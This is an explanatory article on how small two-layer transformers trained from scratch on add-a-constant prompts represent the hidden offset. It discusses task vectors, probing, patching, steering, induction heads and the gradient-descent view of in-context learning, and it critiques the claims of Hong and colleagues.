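# Small transformers trained from scratch on in-context arithmetic, and what they show about how models represent a hidden parameter

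## What is an in-context arithmetic task, and what is its latent parameter?

An in-context arithmetic task is a short sequence of number pairs that all follow the same unstated rule, ending with a number whose partner is missing. For example, in the prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the second number in each pair is the first plus 4, so the sequence continues with 6. Researchers use such tasks to study transformers, the type of neural network behind current large language models. The number 4 appears nowhere in the prompt, but if a model reliably answers such prompts, researchers can look inside it for some trace of that number.

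In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues (2025) use this prompt as their example and train very small transformers only on sequences like it. These models do in-context learning, which means they solve a task from examples in the input, with no change to their weights (the numbers set during training). In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) formalized this idea in a way that later work has largely kept. A prompt is a list x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), and so on, followed by a query x. A model can learn a class of functions in context if, for most functions f in the class, it approximates f(x) well for the query.

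In the add-k task, the class contains only functions of the form y = x + k, with one fixed k per sequence. This k, called the offset, is the task's latent parameter, a quantity that generated the examples but is never written in them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes training data of this kind as drawn in two steps, first a hidden value and then a sequence that depends on it. For the prompt above, the first step gives k = 4. The second gives the inputs 5, 3, 1 and 2, and a program writes x + 4 after each input except the last.

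Without noise, one example is enough to determine k, because k = y − x. The pair "5, 9" gives 9 − 5 = 4, and the other two pairs add no information. Other tasks in the same family need more examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the rule z = (ax + by) mod 29, where the hidden pair (a, b) identifies the task. A single example there gives one equation with two unknowns, which leaves 29 possible pairs unless x and y are both zero. Garg and colleagues' main task hides a list of 20 numbers, and determining them takes 20 examples. Noise increases the number of examples needed, because each example then gives only an estimate.

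One example is enough to determine k only if the solver already assumes that the rule is to add a constant. Otherwise, the pair "5, 9" could also fit y = 2x − 1 or "always answer 9". A model trained only on adding a constant can rely on that assumption. A general-purpose language model also has to work out which kind of rule applies, and the second pair, "3, 7", helps by ruling out both alternatives.

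### The prompt inside a two-layer transformer

A transformer works on tokens, the units of its vocabulary. In Hong and colleagues' models, every integer from 0 up to a limit is a single token, so the prompt without punctuation is seven tokens: 5 9 3 7 1 5 2. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers (128 in these models) that training adjusts. Models of this type usually add a second list of numbers that marks the token's position. Position matters here because the token 5 occurs once as an input and once as an answer.

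These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer of the transformer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions. If h is the vector at some position, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + (output of the attention heads)

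h″ = h′ + (output of the MLP)

An attention head moves information between positions. It gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, and the weights sum to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, passes it through a learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) uses only the vector at one position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The residual stream is therefore the only channel that carries information between components across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition.

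With one head per layer, two layers are enough for the following route:

1. In layer 1, at the position of the 9, the head attends to the 5 just before it and copies it over. The stream at that position now holds both numbers.
2. The layer-1 MLP turns the pair (5, 9) into a vector that stands for the difference, 4. The same happens at the 7 and at the second 5.
3. In layer 2, at the final position, the head attends to those three places with a weight of about one third each. The average of three copies of "4" is "4", and the stream now holds the query 2 together with the offset.
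4. The layer-2 MLP turns 2 and 4 into a vector that stands for 6. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and 6 gets the highest.

The route requires one layer to pass information to the next. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a first-layer head writes something into the residual stream and a second-layer head reads it later. The architecture doesn't force a trained model to work this way, so whether it does has to be tested. Hong and colleagues report that the offset becomes readable at the second layer's attention and the answer in that layer's MLP, which is consistent with steps 3 and 4.

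### Trained from scratch, or pretrained

A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and sees only the task under study. Garg and colleagues state that they do not fine-tune an existing language model or train on actual text. In the add-k task, the token 5 is therefore no more related to 6 than to 80 when training begins. If the trained model arranges numbers or offsets in some order, it learned that order from the training sequences.

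In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the add-k task to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general language model pretrained on a huge body of text, without training it on the task. Llama has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. The small model has two layers, two heads in total and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. Because Llama was pretrained, what they find in it may reflect either the five examples in the prompt or how it handles numbers in general.

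### Task vectors

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike its weights, they change with the input. A task vector is an activation vector that stands for the task. For the small add-k model, Hong and colleagues compute it by running 200 sequences with the same offset and averaging the output of the second layer's attention at the last position. The inputs and queries differ from sequence to sequence, so their effects tend to average out, while the effect of the shared offset remains.

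The idea came from work on large models. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model compresses its examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query. They gave the model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an unrelated word, "Plum →", in place of the query "Corn →", and recorded the activation at the final arrow at an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded one. Across 18 tasks, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the model without the inserted vector reached 10–20%. In another test, they left examples of "next letter" in the prompt and inserted the vector for "convert to upper case". The model converted to upper case 77% of the time.

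Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different method. They first averaged the activation at the last token over many prompts for one task and added the average to a prompt without examples. On the antonym task, GPT-J then gave a correct antonym 24.3% of the time. Next, they measured which attention heads had the most causal influence on the answers and summed the average outputs of only those heads, ten of them in GPT-J. Across six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, adding this "function vector" raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the plain average raised it to only 9.5%, so the vector's effect depends heavily on where in the model it is collected.

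Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" for a direction in a model's weight space, and Hendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they are overloading the term. Here it refers only to activations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that task vectors also emerge in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a test for whether a task vector has formed. Accuracy with the vector inserted should be close to ordinary in-context accuracy and higher than accuracy with no examples.

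Researchers still don't agree on what counts as a task vector. Yan and colleagues complain that researchers choose layers and methods largely ad hoc, sometimes with contradictory results. They define a task vector as the average activation over sequences that share a latent value, minus the average over all sequences, in the limit of long sequences. Apart from the subtraction and the limit, this is close to what Hong and colleagues compute.

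### Tools for reading activations and for changing them

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that activations had two entries instead of 128, and that the task vectors for the offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 were (1, 0.1), (4, −0.1), (7, −0.1) and (10, 0.1).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that takes up most of what remains, and so on. Variance explained is the share of the total variation that lies along the chosen directions. In the toy example the first direction is the horizontal axis. The squared distances from the mean add up to 45 along it and to 0.04 along the other axis, so the first component explains 45/45.04, or about 99.9%. (The four points lie on a very shallow curve, which a figure of 99.9% does not reveal.)

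A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a quantity from a model's activations. Here the regression would have a weight of 1 on the first entry and 0 on the second. For a new activation of (6.8, 0.3), it would return 6.8, which is closest to an offset of 7.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run, to see how the output changes. For example, the original prompt has offset 4 and query 2, so its answer is 6. A second prompt, "5, 12. 3, 10. 1, 8. 6,", has offset 7 and query 6, so its answer is 13. We can copy the second layer's attention output at the last position from the second run into the first. If the model then outputs 9, which is 2 + 7, the copied activation carried the offset. If it outputs 13, the activation carried the finished answer. If it still outputs 6, the model gets its offset from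 somewhere else. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses this design on a small transformer, and compares the patched model's output with that of a predictor that takes the task from one sequence and the current symbol from the other.

Steering adds or substitutes a chosen vector in the activations to change the output in an intended way. The vector need not come from an actual run. In the toy example, two thirds of the vector for offset 1 plus one third of the vector for offset 10 is (4, 0.1), which is very close to the vector for offset 4. Given offset-1 examples and the query 2, a model would normally answer 3. If steering with the mixture works, it answers 6. The distinction between steering and patching is not sharp, and Hu and colleagues count adding a vector as a form of patching.

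PCA and linear probes find only correlations, because they describe activations the model has already produced, whereas patching and steering change the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction and states that probing offers "no causal guarantees". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe can succeed because it picks up something merely correlated with its target, or it can find information that later layers never use. Probe results are easy to misread in addition tasks. If the stream at some position holds both x and y in linear form, a linear probe can compute y − x itself and report the offset, even though the model never computed the difference. Hong and colleagues introduce their probes as a source of causal evidence, which claims too much. The causal evidence in their study comes from steering.

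Interventions have limits too. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims, lists several that patching relies on. One is that the inserted activation does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. Heimersheim and Nanda, whose guidance *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) follows, treat a successful patch as evidence that a component contributes under one particular set-up, which is less than a full account of the algorithm.

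### What "geometry" means

Each offset has its own task vector. The geometry of the representation consists of the distances between these vectors, their order, and whether they fall on a line or a curve. The individual coordinates matter little, because rotating all the vectors together changes the coordinates but not the geometry. Three idealised arrangements of the vectors for offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 show how this geometry can differ.

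| Arrangement of the four vectors | Variance explained by each principal component | Halfway between the vectors for 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a line, in order | 100% | The vector for 4 |
| On a circle that closes after 12 steps | 50%, 50% | The centre of the circle, equally far from all four |
| All equally far from each other | 33%, 33%, 33% | A point equally far from 4 and 10 |

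A periodic code represents a number by its sine and cosine at one or more periods, and the circle is the simplest such code. With a period of 12, the offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 lie at the corners of a square, so 10 is as close to 1 as 4 is. In the last arrangement, the vectors serve only as labels, and their positions don't reflect that 4 lies between 1 and 7.

A probe trained to tell the four offsets apart could score perfectly on all three arrangements. Steering would distinguish the line from the other two, because averaging the vectors for 1 and 7 produces the vector for 4 only on the line.

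## Why train a small model from scratch instead of studying a large one?

If the task vectors for different offsets lie on a line, researchers want to know why. The cause is hard to find in a pretrained model such as Llama-3-8B, because its training text contained many numbers. But when researchers train a small model from scratch, they create all of its training data.

### What the experimenter controls

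A researcher who gives add-k prompts to Llama knows the offset in each prompt, but not which offsets appeared in its training data, how often, or in what form. With a small model trained from scratch, the researcher knows every offset in the training data. In the four-task version of the experiment in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, for example, the model trains only on offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10.

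Pretraining can also build structure into the embeddings of number tokens. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the token "108", whose embedding may mark it as divisible by two before the model reads any examples. The add-k model starts training without this structure.

Retraining a small model also takes little compute. The add-k models train for 1,000 iterations, and Hong and colleagues ran these experiments on a P100 and a V100, two older types of GPU. Their experiments on existing language models took about 160 hours on H200s, a much newer type, even without any training from scratch. To see what happens when the offsets are closer together, they can change the program that generates the data and train again.

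The same kind of experiment takes far more compute with language models, even modest ones. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether adding copied snippets to the training text changes in-context learning. They pretrained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on four versions of the data, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens for each 1-billion-parameter model. To save compute, they chose the length and frequency of the snippets using only the smallest model. Developers of the largest language models can rarely repeat a training run for a question like this.

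Finally, researchers can inspect every part of the small model. It has two attention heads, so there is only one pair whose interaction they need to understand, while Llama-3-8B has more than 500,000 pairs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) estimate that the computation needed to test a model by removing each head in turn grows roughly as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, because the number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33 and the computation for each test grows as N. A model a thousand times larger therefore takes about ten thousand times as much computation to examine this way.

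### Does control over training explain the geometry?

Hong and colleagues contrast their small models with Hu and colleagues' study of Llama. They write that full control over training lets them conclude that "the geometry of the task vector only arises from the latent task structure".

The model saw no text outside its training data, so nothing it learned elsewhere can explain the line. But a training run also depends on the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The experimenter's choice of offsets for the data matters too.

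The architecture, the optimiser and the random seed could each affect the shape that the task vectors form. The second layer has a single attention head, so whatever that layer contributes about the offset has to pass through one weighted average. A model with more heads might divide the information between them. The optimiser, AdamW, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Many arrangements of task vectors could produce correct answers, and this training procedure may simply tend to reach a line within 1,000 iterations. Hong and colleagues mention no repeat runs with other seeds for the add-k task, whereas Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues report similar patterns across several training runs of their own small models.

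The choice of offsets seems to matter. In an appendix to the same paper, Hong and colleagues trained on 32 offsets spaced 1 apart, instead of up to 16 spaced 3 apart, and the task vectors no longer lay on a line. The rule was still "add a constant", so if "latent task structure" means that rule, it can't be the only cause of the shape. If the phrase also covers the number and spacing of the offsets, the claim still holds, but then the line depends on the training set. The run with 32 offsets also used larger batches and reached lower accuracy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spacing.

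The way the data encodes numbers may matter too. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on facts from finite groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves much like addition, such as adding hours on a clock face. They reassigned the tokens for each sequence, so "k" might stand for 3 o'clock in one sequence and 7 o'clock in the next. Earlier small models, trained on modular addition with fixed tokens, had learned to represent numbers with sines and cosines. Todd and Brinkmann's models instead learned to copy answers from earlier facts, to recognise the element that acts like zero, and to rule out answers that other facts had already used. A single attention head did most of the copying. Patching it raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08.

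In the add-k models, every integer always has the same token, and the line may depend on that. The two sets of experiments differ in more than whether tokens keep their meaning, so comparing them doesn't isolate that effect.

To show that only the data affects how a model represents the hidden parameter, researchers would have to keep the data fixed while they vary the seed, width and optimiser, then keep those fixed while they vary the offsets in the data. Small models make these experiments practical, but researchers still have to run them to learn what effect each factor has.

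### Why the task has only one step

Hong and colleagues also study a task with two steps. In "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," the answer is Ottawa, and one way to find it is to identify the city's country and then that country's capital. A two-layer model trained on number pairs can't do this task because its training data contains no geography, so they used Gemma-2-27B, a pretrained model from Google. They first had to find which of its many heads carry information about the country. They then replaced the activations of one group of two heads with activations from prompts that ask for the calling code of a university's country. In more than 40% of cases, the model's top answer became the capital of the university's country.

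The add-k task has one hidden number and one operation, and it requires no outside knowledge, so there are fewer possible explanations for how a model gets its answer. On a richer task, even a small model can have several ways to reach the same answer. In the group task of Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, a model can complete "dp =" with "p" because "dp = p" appeared earlier, or because "dc = c" shows that d acts like zero in addition. They had to build five datasets to tell such strategies apart.

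Because the small model is so simple, it can't show how an offset inferred from examples combines with stored knowledge, such as familiarity with addition problems, or how a model keeps an intermediate result and uses it in a later step. Using intermediate results this way may depend on size, since Hong and colleagues found only a weak and noisy version of the city-to-capital circuit in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. A model trained only on adding constants also doesn't have to tell adding from multiplying or copying. Its 128-number residual stream has little else to represent, so the offsets may be arranged more neatly than in a model that has to distinguish many kinds of task.

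### Induction heads

Whether findings from small models carry over to large ones has to be tested. The best-known finding that did carry over is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, first described in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, they make the model more likely to predict B next.

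This takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. In the sequence "5 9 3 7 5", the position of the 9 now also holds the information that a 5 came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final 5 looks for a position that a 5 came before. It finds the 9, attends to it and raises the score of 9 as the next token.

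A normal one-layer model can't do this, because the attention score would have to depend on the token before the one attended to, and there is no earlier layer to pass that information along. The mechanism also can't solve most add-k prompts by itself. It would answer "5, 9. 3, 7. 5," correctly, but it would fail on "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," because the query 2 has not appeared before and there is nothing to copy.

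Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. To test whether the two were connected, they changed the architecture so that each attention head could mix information about a token with information about the one before it. One-layer models could then form induction heads, and in-context learning appeared in them too. They also removed heads from trained models, and in small models without MLPs, nearly all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

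They were careful to grade their evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small, without MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no removal experiments for its full-scale models. It describes heads in a 40-layer model that copied random sequences and also did more abstract things, such as matching words across English, French and German. But these examples don't show how much of in-context learning such heads explain.

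Later work has confirmed that induction heads matter in larger models, at least for copying and pattern completion. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model's performance dropped sharply but stayed above chance. MLPs may matter for copying too. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a 2026 study of eight small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head itself.

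The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning has held up less well. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which Todd, Li and colleagues used to build function vectors. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on prompts with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. Removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced it about as much as removing random heads, at least in models above 1 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have been misleading about the larger ones.

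Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between early and late tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models with more than 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same disagreement between the two measures in three other models. The two kinds of head are also related, since many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later.

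Sabry and Belz added copied snippets to the training data. This reliably increased induction-head activity but hardly changed performance on standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best variant with snippets scored 24.3, against 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. On simple function-like tasks, the model without snippets did best. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt performance more than removing random ones, so these heads do contribute. However, more induction-head activity doesn't mean better in-context learning.

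The small models revealed a real mechanism that researchers then found in much larger ones, but they were a poor guide to how much of the larger models' in-context learning it explains. The same could be true of the add-k models. Finding that task vectors lie on a line in a two-layer transformer is a reason to look for such a line in Llama, but it is little evidence of how much of Llama's behaviour the line would explain.

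### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

A second idea from small models, still in dispute, is that a transformer reading its examples performs gradient descent on a much smaller model that exists only in its activations. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In-context learning doesn't change the transformer's own weights, so the updates would apply only to the smaller model.

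von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how this could work for linear regression. Suppose that each sequence hides a slope w and that every example satisfies y = wx. With N examples, the average error of a guess w is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

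so the prediction for a new input x is

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention head can compute the last formula directly. It multiplies each example's answer yᵢ by the weight xᵢx, the product of that example's input and the query, and adds the results. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the weights are 3 and 6, and the sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. With η = 0.4 and N = 2, the prediction is 6, which is correct for y = 2x. The head must be linear, meaning it lacks the softmax function that normally makes attention weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

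Weights worked out by hand show that a transformer can do gradient descent, but training may not find such weights, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out. To test whether training would find them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, with ten examples per sequence and ten numbers per input. Across five seeds, the trained layer's error matched that of one gradient step, and its predictions were almost the same. Blending the trained weights with the ones worked out by hand did not change the error. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues showed theoretically that such a model, at its optimum, performs one step of "preconditioned" gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the step.

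The evidence is very good for this narrow setting. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process, but they hypothesised that in-context learning in language models emerges through similar mechanisms.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to that extension. They distinguish the claim that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent from the claim that pretrained language models do so on any well-defined task. They argue that the small-model work supports the first claim but offers little support for the second, partly because the small models train on exactly the kind of sequence they are later tested on, while language models pick up in-context learning from ordinary text. This objection also applies to the add-k models.

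They also compared LLaMA-7B with the weights that von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand, which are mostly zeros. At LLaMA-7B's width, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the hand-built matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer zeros. This argument is weak because von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that many different matrices give the same result as long as certain products match.

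The order of the examples is a better test. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably, more than those of models fine-tuned with versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but an approximate match is still possible.

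Lastly, Shen and colleagues compared giving LLaMA-7B examples in the prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. In-context learning was usually more accurate. On the news task, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was only 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512. The two methods also favoured different tokens. But the small model that supposedly learns inside the transformer could be anywhere in it, and they acknowledge that they could test only a few candidate locations. They conclude that the equivalence is "an open hypothesis".

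It remains one for pretrained models. Theoretical work on small models has continued, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to classification and to attention with softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a more general approach. Let a be the attention output for the query without the examples, a′ the output with them, and W the first matrix of the MLP that follows. The MLP computes Wa′. It would compute exactly the same thing without the examples if W changed by

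ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because ΔW multiplied by a is W(a′ − a). Examples in the prompt therefore have the same effect as a small change in the weights. This holds for any weights, including random ones, so by itself it says nothing about whether a model has learned to learn. Dherin and colleagues also show that one can write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they concede that this is largely a matter of algebra, since any sequence of additive changes can take that form. They obtain an exact match with gradient descent on a regression error only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

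In the add-k task, a model's answers can't show whether it is better described as doing gradient descent or as averaging differences. Suppose a model starts from a guess of k = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the average squared error, (1/2N) Σ (xᵢ + k − yᵢ)². The new value of k is the average of yᵢ − xᵢ, which is 4 for the prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,". A model that subtracts within each pair and averages the results does the same arithmetic and gets the same number.

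## What happens inside a two-layer model that learns to add a constant?

Hong and colleagues examined the model's activations and then altered them to learn how it finds the offset, which its answers to add-k prompts don't show. They posted a preprint in June 2025 and published the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, they describe subspaces of the activations in which "the geometry cleanly reflects the underlying parameterization". For the add-k task, this means that the offsets lie along a line in numerical order. The main add-k results appear unchanged from the preprint, based on a summary of the conference version.

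### The model and its training data

The small model resembles GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, but has only two layers, with one attention head in each. Its residual stream is 128 numbers wide. If its MLPs are four times as wide as the stream, as in GPT-2, the model has roughly 400,000 weights.

Its vocabulary consists of 100 number tokens, from 0 to 99. A test prompt contains four examples and a query, which makes nine tokens. The offsets start at 1 and go up in steps of 3. Hong and colleagues trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 offsets. (They state the vocabulary size and the number of examples for the two-offset model and mention no change for the others.)

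During training, the model predicts the second number of every pair in the sequence. It can only guess at the first pair, because it hasn't seen a complete example. With four equally common offsets, the best guess is right about 25% of the time. From the second pair on, the model has all the information it needs. Hong and colleagues report about 100% accuracy on both training and test data for 4, 8 and 16 offsets. That figure must exclude predictions on the first pair.

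Training runs for 1,000 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.001, a warm-up over the first 100 iterations, and a weight decay of 0.01. Each iteration uses a batch of 500 sequences, so the model processes 500,000 sequences in total.

The number of distinct sequences is less clear. Hong and colleagues write that the training data contains "5000K sequences". This probably means 5,000 sequences for each offset, since K is their symbol for the number of offsets and they use it that way later in the same sentence. The model would then go through all of the sequences several times. K could also mean "thousand", but there would be little reason to prepare five million sequences and use only 500,000. Elsewhere in the appendix, they also write out a large number of sequences in full, as "200 000".

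| Number of offsets | Largest offset | Different additions with a result up to 99 | Training sequences, at 5,000 per offset | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 378 | 20,000 | 25 |
| 8 | 22 | 708 | 40,000 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 46 | 1,224 | 80,000 | 6.25 |

On either reading, nearly every test prompt is new to the model. For offset 1, each of the five inputs in a sequence can take 99 values, so there are 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, possible sequences. But the model has seen the individual additions in training. The training data contains 5,000 sequences of five pairs for each offset, or 25,000 pairs, so each addition appears at least 250 times if the inputs are spread evenly.

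The near-perfect test accuracy shows that the model can identify the offset from a new combination of examples and then correctly do an addition it saw in training, but not that it can add two numbers it has never seen added. With four offsets, a table of 378 answers would be enough for the addition step, and a model with 400,000 weights could easily store that table.

### Activations group by offset

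Hong and colleagues began with the model trained on two offsets, 1 and 4. They ran 200 sequences for each offset and recorded the output of the second layer's attention at the last position, where the model reads the query. They then compared the resulting 400 vectors in pairs, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors formed two clear groups, one for each offset. Hong and colleagues say that the model "disentangles" the offsets, meaning that the vector depends much more on the offset than on the particular numbers in the prompt.

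For example, the sequences "3, 4. 50, 51. 27, 28. 9, 10. 62," and "80, 81. 12, 13. 35, 36. 71, 72. 44," have no numbers in common, but they have the same offset, so their vectors should be similar. If the attention head only copied the examples' numbers to the last position, the vectors would differ considerably. The grouping is therefore evidence that the model has already extracted something the examples share.

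But this is weak evidence about how the model represents the offsets, because two offsets would form two groups whether the model treated them as quantities or as unrelated labels. Two offsets also can't show whether the model arranges offsets along a line, since any two points lie on one.

### The offset becomes readable before the answer

In the conference version, according to the summary, Hong and colleagues describe a task as two functions applied in turn, F = R ∘ C, where C extracts a hidden concept and R turns that concept into an output. In the add-k task, C would take the examples and return k, and R would add k to the query x.

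To find where each of these happens, they trained one set of linear probes to predict the offset and another to predict the final answer. The probes used activations from four places: the output of the first layer's MLP, the output of the second layer's attention, and the hidden layer and output of the second layer's MLP. The offset became readable at the second layer's attention, and the answer in the second layer's MLP.

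The model could have computed the offset at the last position in the first layer. That layer's head could attend to both numbers of the fourth example, with a weight of 0.3 on the input and 0.7 on the answer. The unequal weights would preserve which number was which, so the layer's MLP could turn the pair into an offset, and a probe on the MLP's output should find it. The probe results count against this shortcut and fit a longer route, in which the first layer computes the difference within each pair and the second layer's attention brings the results to the last position. They don't rule the shortcut out, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a non-linear form.

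The result for the answer is less surprising. The probe reads only what the attention head adds to the residual stream, and the query reaches the second MLP through the stream itself. Unless the head also attends to the query, its output contains only one of the two numbers needed for the sum, so the answer is very unlikely to be readable there, however the model works.

Hong and colleagues describe the probes as predicting the "task type", which means that the probes classify the offset rather than estimate k as a number. They introduce the probes in the same passage as the two-offset model. If they used that model, the probes only had to distinguish offset 1 from offset 4, and random guessing would be right half the time.

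A probe could also succeed if the attention head merely copied the examples' inputs and answers to the last position, because the probe could then compute the offset by subtraction. The similarity measurements are evidence against this. Copied inputs and answers would vary between sequences with the same offset, and the strong grouping suggests that most of this variation is absent from the vector that the probe receives.

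Both are still correlational, so neither can show that the second MLP uses the offset the probe finds, although Hong and colleagues present the probes as causal evidence. They describe no patching experiment for the add-k model, so only steering can test whether the MLP uses the offset.

### The task vectors lie on a line

Hong and colleagues then applied PCA to the task vectors of the models with 4, 8 and 16 offsets. In all three, the first principal component explained more than 99.9% of the variance, and the vectors appeared along it in order of offset.

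This result is stronger evidence when there are more offsets. Four vectors can vary in at most three directions, so the first component would explain 33% of the variance even if the vectors were all equally far from each other. Sixteen vectors can vary in up to 15 directions, so in the same case it would explain under 7%. The vectors are also less likely to be in numerical order by chance. If the vectors for four offsets fell along a line at random, they would be in ascending or descending order one time in 12. For 16 offsets, the chance is about one in ten trillion.

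It is also possible to work out roughly how close to the line the vectors must be. Suppose that K vectors are evenly spaced along it, with a gap of s between neighbours. Their squared distances from the mean, measured along the line, add up to

s² K(K² − 1) / 12

For K = 16 this is 340s². If the first component explains 99.9% of the variance, the squared distances from the line add up to about 0.34s². Averaged over the 16 vectors, that gives a typical distance of 0.15s, or about 15% of the gap between neighbours. For K = 4, the same calculation gives less than 4%. The 16 vectors may therefore bend or scatter slightly more than the four, but a line describes both sets very well.

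This line describes the task vectors, which are averages, so individual sequences may be more scattered. It also describes offsets spaced 3 apart, but when Hong and colleagues trained on 32 offsets spaced 1 apart, the line became a curve.

The variance explained also doesn't show that the vectors are evenly spaced. Suppose the model placed each offset at the logarithm of its value. The offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10 would then be at 0, 0.60, 0.85 and 1 along the line. They would still be in order, and the first component would explain 100% of the variance, but the vectors for 7 and 10 would be much closer together than those for 1 and 4. A point one third of the way along would correspond to an offset of about 2, whereas on an evenly spaced line it would correspond to 4. Steering can therefore distinguish the two models, even though the first component explains 100% of the variance in both.

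### Steering along the line

Hong and colleagues steered the model with mixtures of two task vectors. Let t₁ be the vector for the smallest offset, k₁, and t_K the vector for the largest, k_K. For a sequence with the smallest offset, the steering vector is

(1 − β)t₁ + βt_K

where β is a number from 0 to 1. If the model treats the line as a scale, it should behave as if the offset were

(1 − β)k₁ + βk_K

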